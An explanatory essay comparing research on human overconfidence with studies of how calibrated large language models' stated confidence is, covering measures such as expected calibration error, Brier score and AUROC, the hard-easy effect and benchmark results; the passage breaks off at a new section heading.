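# What research on human overconfidence can and cannot teach about AI systems

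## What is overconfidence, and how is it measured?

Overconfidence is being surer than the facts justify about an answer, one's own performance or how one compares with other people. Psychologists and economists have studied it for about fifty years. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) lists wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles among the things researchers have tried to explain by it. More recently, computer scientists have measured something similar in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When users ask these models how sure they are, the models' stated confidence tends to exceed their accuracy.

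Overconfidence may have different causes in people and in language models. Common explanations of human overconfidence appeal to self-esteem or status, and a language model may have neither to protect. A finding about people carries over to models only if whatever produces it in people has some counterpart in the model. Researchers have also used "overconfidence" for three different errors, so we need to define the word before comparing people with models.

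### Three forms of overconfidence

Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did. A student who believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher than one does, as when a student guesses that his score was the best in the class although half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief or estimate is right. If a hundred students are each 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, then as a group they were too sure, since only about ten should have been wrong. Those twenty also underestimated their scores, so people can be overprecise without thinking too highly of themselves.

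By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, and researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same psychological causes. To see whether they go together, Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes each, some easy, some hard and some in between. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The measure of overplacement has to allow for the fact that some people really are better than others, so it subtracts the true difference from the believed one:

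overplacement = (own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

If a student expects to score 2 points and the other person to score 4, but both score 1, she has overestimated herself by one point and underplaced herself by two.

The real students did much the same. On the hard quizzes they averaged 0.71 right answers and believed they had 1.50, an overestimation of 0.79, yet they underplaced themselves by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes they underestimated their scores by 0.22 and overplaced themselves by 0.48. Across the eighteen quizzes, overestimation and overplacement were negatively correlated (−0.64). This reversal is related to the hard-easy effect, the tendency of hard questions to produce overconfidence and easy ones underconfidence. Overprecision, however, appeared at every level of difficulty. A student could therefore be overconfident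 in one sense and underconfident in another on the same quiz, so a study that reports "overconfidence" without saying which kind omits essential information.

### Calibration and discrimination

In many experiments, people answer questions and say how likely each answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident, they are right 80% of the time. A calibration curve plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

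The simplest measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' average reported confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

For example, someone might answer ten questions, giving 90% confidence to five of them and 60% to the other five. If they get four of the first group and two of the second right, their mean confidence is 75% and their accuracy is 60%, so their overconfidence is 15 percentage points.

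To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. They find the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. For example, if one bin has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and an equally large bin has 60% confidence and 40% accuracy, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, and the expected calibration error is 0.15.

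The Brier score does not require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the example, the squared difference is 0.01 for each right answer at 90% and 0.81 for the wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The ten squared differences add up to 2.25, so the average is 0.225.

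Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. None of the numbers above measures it directly. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The six right answers and four wrong ones in the example make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

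Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only what the person says about them.

| Confidence stated for the two groups | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Overconfidence is zero in the second row only because too much confidence in one group cancels too little in the other. Expected calibration error counts both errors, but it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an expected calibration error of 0.15 on true-or-false trivia, and OpenAI's o3 had the same score on science questions. Gemini was 99% confident and 85% right, while o3 was 83% confident and 98% right.

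The person in the third row says "60%" every time, which is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling good answers from bad. The Brier score is the only measure in the table that reflects both miscalibration and this failure to separate answers, and it is worst for this person, behind even the overconfident person in the first row. It reflects both because it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy (the resolution), plus a term that depends only on how often the answers are right. For the first row, this is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

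The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right, and reports a probability *p*, expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.7.

### Testing for overprecision

Measuring confidence in single answers cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy illustrate this with a quiz question that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Suppose people answer questions like this with 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time. They have overestimated their chance of success and have also been too certain of a fact, but both errors produce the same 20-point gap, and no analysis can divide it between them. The method also cannot show overprecision together with underestimation, because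 being too sure that one's answer is wrong means being too sure that the other answer is right. About 74% of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted used this method. Michael and colleagues also used it on models, and they point out that it confounds the two errors in the same way.

One remedy is to ask people how they did on a whole test. A student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed shows both overprecision and underestimation.

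Researchers can also measure overconfidence by asking for a range. In the usual test of overprecision, people answer questions such as "How long is the Nile?" with an interval that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. Over many questions, the share of intervals that contain it, called the hit rate, should be about 90%. A lower rate means that the intervals are too narrow. Earlier studies typically found hit rates between 30% and 50%.

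Moore and Healy found milder overconfidence with a different method. Instead of asking students for an interval, they had them use sliders to spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible quiz scores, and paid them according to a proper scoring rule. From each spread, the researchers then worked out the range closest to 90% confidence. These ranges held 90.5% of the students' probability on average but contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The hit rate was 55.1% before a quiz, when students had not seen the questions, and 85.6% just after it, still below 90%. Some of the dramatic figures in the older literature may therefore reflect how little people knew about the quantities they were estimating, as well as how they judge their own knowledge.

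A hit rate, like calibration, is a poor measure of how useful estimates are. A person could reach exactly 90% by giving absurdly wide intervals for nine questions and, for the tenth, an interval that can't contain the answer.

### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example question "Who directed Fight Club?" To answer it, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and might get "David". It adds that token to the text and runs the model again, which might yield "Fincher". A chatbot produces every answer this way, including any statement about how sure it is.

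Training has three main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in passages from an enormous collection of writing. An algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to give the true next token a higher probability. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens.

The second stage is preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its scores are used to train the language model to give answers that raters would like. In the third stage, reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test, and is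 trained to make more attempts like the successful ones. Developers use this stage heavily for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers may mix or repeat the later stages, and each stage can change how confident a model appears. Improvements in AI increasingly come from work done after the initial training, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

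### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how likely it is to be right. The probability it reports, in words or numbers, is its stated confidence, for instance "75%" when someone asks how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose their internal probabilities, so asking is often the only option.

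Where those probabilities are available, a researcher can use the token probability, which is the probability the model's output layer assigns to a piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, this might be the probability of the letter C compared with A, B and D. For an open question, the researcher can let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". If an answer has several tokens, the researcher has to combine their probabilities. One common method is to take the geometric mean, which is 0.6 if "David" has a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" 0.4.

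The third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If it names Fincher in 40 of 100 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, its confidence in Fincher by this measure is 40%. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel with a theory of human confidence, which holds that people feel more sure the more the candidate answers they think of agree with one another.

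Papers sometimes use these labels differently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" to mean a single figure averaged from the probabilities of the digits the model would use to state its confidence. This figure is a finer measure of stated confidence, but it doesn't directly measure how probable the answer itself was.

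### Why the readings disagree

The three methods can give very different results for the same model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten repeated answers on 842 questions, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. After a calibration step, stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error of agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The calibrated figures stayed close to the models' average accuracy whatever the question, much like the person in the table who always says "60%". The models are small by current standards, but this point about measurement does not depend on their size.

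Even stated confidence depends on how it is elicited. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three measures barely correlated with one another (between −0.07 and 0.25). A model that is 90% sure should expect to gain 0.7 points by answering and none by passing, yet the models passed on about 27% of the questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more.

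Part of the disagreement may arise because the readings measure different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted the choice and the answer's correctness about equally well, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68).

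Token probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer, so it would be premature to treat them as a truer measure than stated confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, from a bare question to the prompt that had originally produced the answer and asked for a confidence rating. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. With the bare question, the answers looked underconfident in most of the twenty combinations of model and question set, but with the original prompt they looked overconfident in all twenty. In eight of the twenty, the change also reversed which was better calibrated, token scores or stated confidence.

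Written-out reasoning causes a further problem, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is a very likely next token, however weak the argument for it. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared the two readings in three models. They found that stated confidence was generally slightly better calibrated. Their result need not conflict with Kumaran's, which concerned discrimination and came from models that had not reasoned in writing first.

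### Why none of them is simply what the model believes

Keeling and Street examine whether these readings all measure the same thing, the model's real degree of belief, with varying accuracy, and find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that models plausibly have something like degrees of belief, but that even if they do, there is a real possibility that current methods fail to track them.

A model samples its stated confidence in the same way as any other text, so the figure it gives is one of several it could have given. Repeating the question averages out some of this randomness, but the result still depends on settings that the user controls. The main one is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the first a probability of 73% at the standard temperature of 1. Halving the temperature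 raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. Repeated answers therefore agree more or less often depending on the temperature, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street accept that using the standard temperature and sampling from the full distribution would remove this distortion. We would still need a reason to think that the spread of answers reflects a belief. A model that has picked up a popular misconception may repeat it in every run.

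Another objection to token probabilities is that they are probabilities of words, while beliefs are about facts. If a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all mean that he did, so perhaps their probabilities should be added. But some probability also goes to "probably" and "perhaps", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of the word "yes" with a 12% chance of the word "probably". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change all of these probabilities.

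A model's stated confidence can be compared with its accuracy and found too high whether or not the model believes anything, just as a weather forecast can be well calibrated although the computer that produced it has no beliefs about rain. The question of belief matters more when someone wants to explain why the confidence is too high. In a person, a gap between private belief and public statement may point to boasting or tact. For a model, researchers have several measures of confidence and no agreed way to tell which of them, if any, represents a private belief. Researchers who call a model overconfident therefore have to state which measure they used and how they obtained it.

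## How much overconfidence does the test itself produce?

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention in 1977 to the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Plous describes two of their experiments in *Overconfidence*. In one, people judging whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were right 53% of the time and 68% confident. In the other, people predicting whether stocks would rise or fall were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. According to Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence on general-knowledge questions when people got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfidence when they got more right.

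Suppose a person's confidence always lies halfway between their true accuracy and 75%. They will be 62.5% confident on questions they get right 50% of the time, and 82.5% confident on questions they get right 90% of the time. On a test with 80 of the hard questions and 20 of the easy ones, they will be 8.5 points overconfident (66.5% confidence, 58% accuracy). On a test with 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones, they will be 3.5 points underconfident (78.5% confidence, 82% accuracy). A researcher could therefore report either result for the same person by choosing the questions.

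### Why confidence moves less than accuracy

Random error alone can make people look overconfident. *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examined an apparent contradiction between two lines of research. Psychologists who grouped judgments by how likely the events really were had concluded that people were underconfident, while those who grouped them by how likely people said the events were had concluded that people were overconfident. The paper obtained both results from the same data and showed that accurate private judgments, reported with some random error, would produce them.

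For example, someone answers equal numbers of questions on which their chances of being right are 60%, 75% and 90%, and knows which is which. Half the time they report the right figure. Otherwise they give a neighbouring one, going up and down equally often from 75%. Their reports will average 67.5% on the hardest questions and 82.5% on the easiest, both halfway to 75%. If the same answers are grouped by reported confidence, 85% of those given 90% confidence are right, which looks like overconfidence. Yet across the whole test, confidence and accuracy both average 75%.

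In this example, slips from 60% and 90% can only go towards the middle. Juslin and colleagues point out that real confidence scales have the same property. Confidence on a two-option question runs from 50% to 100%, so a slip can only lower the stated confidence of someone who is certain and can only raise that of someone who is guessing.

Luck has a similar effect, because researchers use the same accuracy figure twice, once to decide how hard a test was and once to calculate overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues imagine four sets of questions on which people are 75% confident and would, in the long run, be 75% right. By chance, they get 80% right on two sets and 70% on the others. The sets with the lower scores look harder, and people appear overconfident on them. The sets with the higher scores look easier, and people appear underconfident. One remedy is to use half the questions to measure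 difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives a general proof. Since overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, its covariance with accuracy across a series of tests is

cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

Overconfidence always falls as tests get easier, a pattern called the hard-easy effect, when average confidence varies less than average accuracy. Perfectly calibrated people meet this condition because of luck. A student who clicks through the experiment without reading it also meets it. If people's true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect could disappear only if the random error in their reports had a standard deviation of at least about 41 percentage points. Estimates from real experiments are between 12 and 17 points.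 Merkle concludes that we can't use the hard-easy effect to learn how good a judge is or how people arrive at their confidence.

### Trick questions

Another explanation is how researchers choose their questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting propose that people who do not know a fact infer it from a cue. To guess which of two German cities is larger, someone might ask whether either has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988/89, the city with a team was larger in 91% of the pairs where only one had a team. A person who has learned this pattern will be about 91% confident, and will be right about that often if the pairs are a random sample.

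Quiz questions are rarely a random sample, because surprising facts make better questions. If a researcher picks too many pairs in which the smaller city has the team, accuracy falls while confidence stays at 91%. On this account, people know roughly how reliable their cues are, and the researcher has chosen too many cases in which they fail.

Juslin and colleagues tested this by collecting studies of two-option general-knowledge questions. Researchers had selected the questions in the usual way for 95 sets, and had sampled them at random from a defined class, such as all the countries of the world, for another 35. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds of set, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from nine points to one.

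Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had objected that random samples produced less overconfidence because they were easier. To answer them, Juslin and colleagues compared only sets with the same accuracy, about 65%. Overconfidence was ten points on the selected sets and five on the random ones. Selection therefore seems to matter beyond its effect on difficulty, although at this accuracy it accounts for only about half of the overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues then corrected 17 of their own random sets for errors at the ends of the scale and for luck. The hard-easy effect shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They caution that each correction rests on assumptions, and that mistakes could accumulate when they are combined.

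Other researchers thought these critiques went too far. Harvey (1997) replied that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct how they choose questions, and that those who attribute overconfidence to random error use the word to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. David Budescu, Wallsten and Wing Tung Au devised a way to separate random error from systematic bias. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) cites their 1997 study as evidence that errors in reporting confidence cannot explain all the miscalibration. Juslin and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions. They accept a modest bias when people estimate ranges, and leave open whether people are biased about their own abilities.

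### Misjudging one's rank

Comparisons with other people raise a similar problem. As the previous section described, Moore and Healy found that students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes while believing that others had done better. Moore and Healy explain this combination with Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how far new evidence should shift a prior expectation. A student who finishes a quiz has only an imperfect impression of how she did, so she should also consider what she expected beforehand. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate of their scores should stay closer to her prior expectation.

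Suppose someone taking a quiz expected everyone to score 5 out of 10, and was equally unsure about how hard the quiz would be, how she would do relative to others and how far to trust her impression of her own score. Under Bayes' rule, she should move two thirds of the way from 5 to her impression when she estimates her own score, and one third of the way when she estimates someone else's. If the quiz is hard, everyone scores 2 and her impression is accurate, she estimates 3 for herself and 4 for the other person. She overestimates her own score by one point and places herself one point below someone she tied with. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 8, she estimates 7 for herself and 6 for the other person, so she underestimates her own score by one point and places herself one point above the other person.

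In one extreme case of underplacement that Moore and Healy cite, students estimated, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student on a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy's account shows that average errors of this kind could arise without any wish to feel superior. It doesn't show that individual students follow Bayes' rule, since no one can observe the impressions they started from.

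Regression towards an average also complicates the Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who did worst on a test overrated themselves most. In Dorst's illustration, people at the 20th percentile place themselves at the 50th, and those at the 50th place themselves at the 60th. If nobody had any idea how they did and everyone guessed the 60th percentile, a person at the 10th percentile would overplace themselves by 50 points, and one at the 90th would underplace themselves by 30. The same pattern would appear even though the weak performers were no worse at judging themselves than the strong ones. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar argument in 2002, combining regression with a general tendency for people to rate themselves above average.

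Kruger and Dunning had proposed that weak performers lack the skills they would need to notice their mistakes. Regression can produce the pattern even if this is false, but it does not rule the explanation out. A better test is whether low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination). Rachel Jansen and colleagues concluded in 2021 that they are, after fitting rational models of self-assessment to data from large samples. So low scorers may well have poorer self-knowledge, but the usual graph of estimated against actual rank cannot establish it.

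Even the claim that most people think they are better than average is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in 2011 that most people in a rational population could believe this. Suppose half of all drivers are careful, with a 5% chance of an accident in a year, and the other half are careless, with a 35% chance. Four fifths of drivers get through the year without an accident. Each of them can rationally put their chance of being in the careful half at about 59%. The remaining fifth should put theirs at 12.5%. Across all drivers, these probabilities average exactly 50%, as they should, although 80% of drivers believe that they are probably better than most.

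Researchers therefore need to know how strongly people believe they are above average, not just how many claim to be. Benoît, Dubra and Moore later measured this in two experiments with easy quizzes. People rated themselves more highly than the rational account allowed, so that account did not explain all of the overplacement.

### Rational people can be miscalibrated

Dorst argues that researchers should not expect even a perfectly rational person to be calibrated on every test. He imagines a woman who can tell from a coin's markings exactly how likely it is to land heads, and who reports that probability as her confidence. Over many tosses she is perfectly calibrated. But in the runs where only 60% of the coins land heads, her confidence averages 72.7%, and in those where 90% do, it averages 77%. Bad luck helps explain the bad runs, and she could not have foreseen it. Likewise, a researcher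 who learns that someone scored badly knows something the person did not know when answering.

Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two cities was larger, drawing the pairs at random from the country's twenty most populous cities. On average, they were 79.8% confident and were right 68.0% of the time. On the questions that fewer than 75% of people answered correctly, confidence was 75.1% and accuracy was 45.2%. On the rest, confidence was 84.7% and accuracy was 92.1%. Sorting questions by how people did on them creates some of this contrast, so Dorst simulated how rational test-takers would have done. The simulated test-takers were also miscalibrated, but less so than the real participants.

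Adding a large random error to rational confidence brought the simulation close to the data, but the simulation almost never produced questions as hard as the real ones. Dorst then tried a version in which a person's evidence about cities could be generally misleading, as if it came from an outdated geography textbook. This version fitted well, but he chose it after seeing the results. The study shows that rational people might look this overconfident, but it is weaker evidence that the participants were rational. It also shows that random sampling does not always remove overconfidence. Participants were overconfident by almost twelve points at 68% accuracy, compared with the roughly three points expected from the trend that Juslin and colleagues found in randomly sampled questions.

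Dorst extends the argument to the narrow ranges that researchers treat as evidence of overprecision. Giving a 90% range amounts to being 95% confident that the true figure is above the lower limit and 95% confident that it is below the upper one. If only 75% of claims made with 95% confidence are true on a hard test, at least 44% of the ranges will miss the true figure. This may explain some of the very low hit rates in older studies, but it does not easily explain why Moore and Healy also found overprecision on easy quizzes.

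Whether miscalibration is irrational matters for a theory of the mind, but it matters less to people who rely on the answers. If a doctor is 90% sure of a set of diagnoses but right about only 70% of them, the patients are in the same danger whether the doctor reasoned badly or reasoned well from an outdated textbook. The same is true for people who rely on a chatbot trained on text that repeated a misconception.

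### Eleven language models on easy and hard questions

None of these statistical explanations depends on self-esteem or a reputation to protect, so they could apply equally to language models. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported the 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy mentioned in the previous section. They had preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have since replaced all of them with newer ones. In five of the six question sets, the models wrote brief reasoning, answered and gave the probability that they were right. In the other set, HaluEval, they rated answers that the researchers supplied.

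Averaging the eleven models' results on each set gives these figures:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% |
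| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a college admission test | 94% | 82% |

The models were overconfident on the first four sets and underconfident on the last two. If the researchers had used only the science and reading questions, they would have reported that language models were underconfident. BoolQ and HaluEval supplied about two thirds of the questions left after cleaning, so the overall figure of nine points depends heavily on them.

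HaluEval needs separate treatment because its "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true. The researchers fixed that share at roughly half, so it does not measure how hard the task was. A model that could spot every false answer would give those 0% and the rest 100%, for an average confidence of 52%. The models' average confidence was higher, which shows that they gave too much credence to false answers.

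The logic puzzles show that difficulty also depends on which model is answering. On the same 86 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 86% confident and got 36% right, while its o3 was 82% confident and got 97% right. The two models reported similar confidence, but GPT-4o was extremely overconfident and o3 was underconfident.

Difficulty alone does not explain the result on BoolQ. The models got 82% of these two-option questions right, which is above the 75% point where underconfidence usually begins, but they were still about ten points overconfident. Juslin and colleagues looked for this kind of result in people answering randomly sampled questions and found no clear case. However, eight of the eleven models scored between 83% and 86%, so they may have missed many of the same questions. If so, those questions may have been misleading, or some of the official answers may have been wrong.

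### Predicting when people will die

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives the sex of an American and a minimum age that person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and estimates the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US government life tables. They therefore know how hard each question is before a model answers it, and a few unlucky answers cannot make a model look overconfident.

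When predictions had to be accurate to within one year, models averaged 34.2% confidence, while the true probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose a little over half as much as the true probability (46 points compared with 82), so the models behaved rather like the imaginary person at the start of this section.

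Reasoning models did much better than the models the researchers classed as chat models. In the table, difficulty is the chance that even the best possible prediction would be wrong.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
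| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence given as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were close to the highest possible score of 56.8%, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in confidence. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, did worst. Its overconfidence rose by 10.0 points for each 10-point increase in difficulty, which means its confidence did not respond to difficulty at all. For the same increase, the overconfidence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose by 0.5 points.

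Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained when they kept only answers with no such evidence. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. Two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and two chat models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all showed almost no strong signs of it, yet the Claude models' confidence followed difficulty much more closely.

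It is less certain that reasoning itself made the difference, because the two groups also included models of different sizes and ages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers counted as a chat model, responded to difficulty much like the reasoning models.

Michael and colleagues describe the hard-easy effect as a parallel between AI and human judgment that helps explain its origins. Merkle's proof limits what we can infer from the parallel, because almost any judge will show the effect, including an excellent one and one who ignores the questions. Finding it in both people and models therefore does not show that the same process produces their confidence. The size of the effect is more informative, because it shows how closely confidence follows difficulty. On LifeEval, the size varied greatly from one model to another.

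### Which comparisons are unsafe

Comparing people and models on the same questions can still be unfair, because the questions may be harder for one group than for the other. If people get 60% of a set of science questions right and models get 96%, the hard-easy effect alone would tend to make the people look overconfident and the models underconfident. The same problem arises when an old model is compared with its successor on one benchmark. If confidence always lay halfway between accuracy and 75%, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 90% would turn 12.5 points of overconfidence into 7.5 points of underconfidence, even though confidence would be no more sensitive to difficulty than before.

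Comparing overconfidence on questions chosen in different ways is also unsafe. A developer who builds a benchmark by discarding every question that current models get right has selected for gaps in the models' knowledge, much like a quiz writer who favours trick questions. The results should not be compared with those of people answering a random sample. Nor should a study of how people rank themselves on an easy task be compared with one of how models estimate their accuracy on a hard task, since difficulty affects overplacement and overestimation in opposite directions.

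A fairer comparison would use questions sampled in the same way for people and models, with the same confidence scale, and on which both were about equally accurate. The questions need not be identical, and often could not be. Researchers should use half of the questions to check that accuracy is similar and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that lucky or unlucky answers do not affect both measurements. If people and models were then both 65% right, but one group was 70% confident and the other 85%, the test's difficulty could not explain the difference.

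## Are language models overconfident in the same way as people?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, came close to a fair comparison of people and models. Both groups answered the same kind of questions on the same confidence scale, and three of the five models came within five points of the people's accuracy. To get questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, the researchers used a program that applied logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and produced 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions. For example, from the fact that Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, the program could infer that the opposite statement was false. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and each answered ten questions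 from a subset of 2,000.

| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |

GPT-4o got nearly as many questions right as people did but was 24 points more confident, so difficulty cannot explain the contrast between them. Four of the five models, all released between 2022 and 2024, had an average confidence of 94% or 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%.

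GPT-3.5's gap of 59 points on these questions is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary ones. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a score of 35% means that something about the questions repeatedly led the model to the wrong answer. The method for generating them came from earlier work on detecting factual errors in language models.

### Confidence that moves too little

Sun and colleagues also measured how each model's accuracy changed with its confidence. When GPT-4o stated 100% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time. Its accuracy fell by about 26 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, so at 90% confidence it was right only about 54% of the time, and its overconfidence had grown from 20 points to 36. People's overconfidence shrank as their confidence fell. They were right 81% of the time when they were certain and 54% of the time when they put their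 chances at 50%, which made them slightly underconfident at the bottom of the scale.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, arguing that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data. But Kruger and Dunning compared weak performers with strong ones, whereas these figures compare one model's more confident answers with its less confident ones. A simpler description is that GPT-4o compressed the confidence scale. Its accuracy rose about as much between 90% and 100% confidence as people's did between 50% and 100%.

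GPT-4o's confidence figures were too high and too close together, but the differences between them were still informative, and someone who knew the pattern could read "90%" as "54%". Even then, the figures would be a weak guide to any single answer, since confidence accounted for only about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right. The pattern also did not hold for Llama 3.2, the smallest model, whose overconfidence did not grow as its confidence fell.

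People and models were unsure about different questions, too. Across questions, the correlation between average human confidence and average model confidence was only 0.08.

### When people see a model's answer

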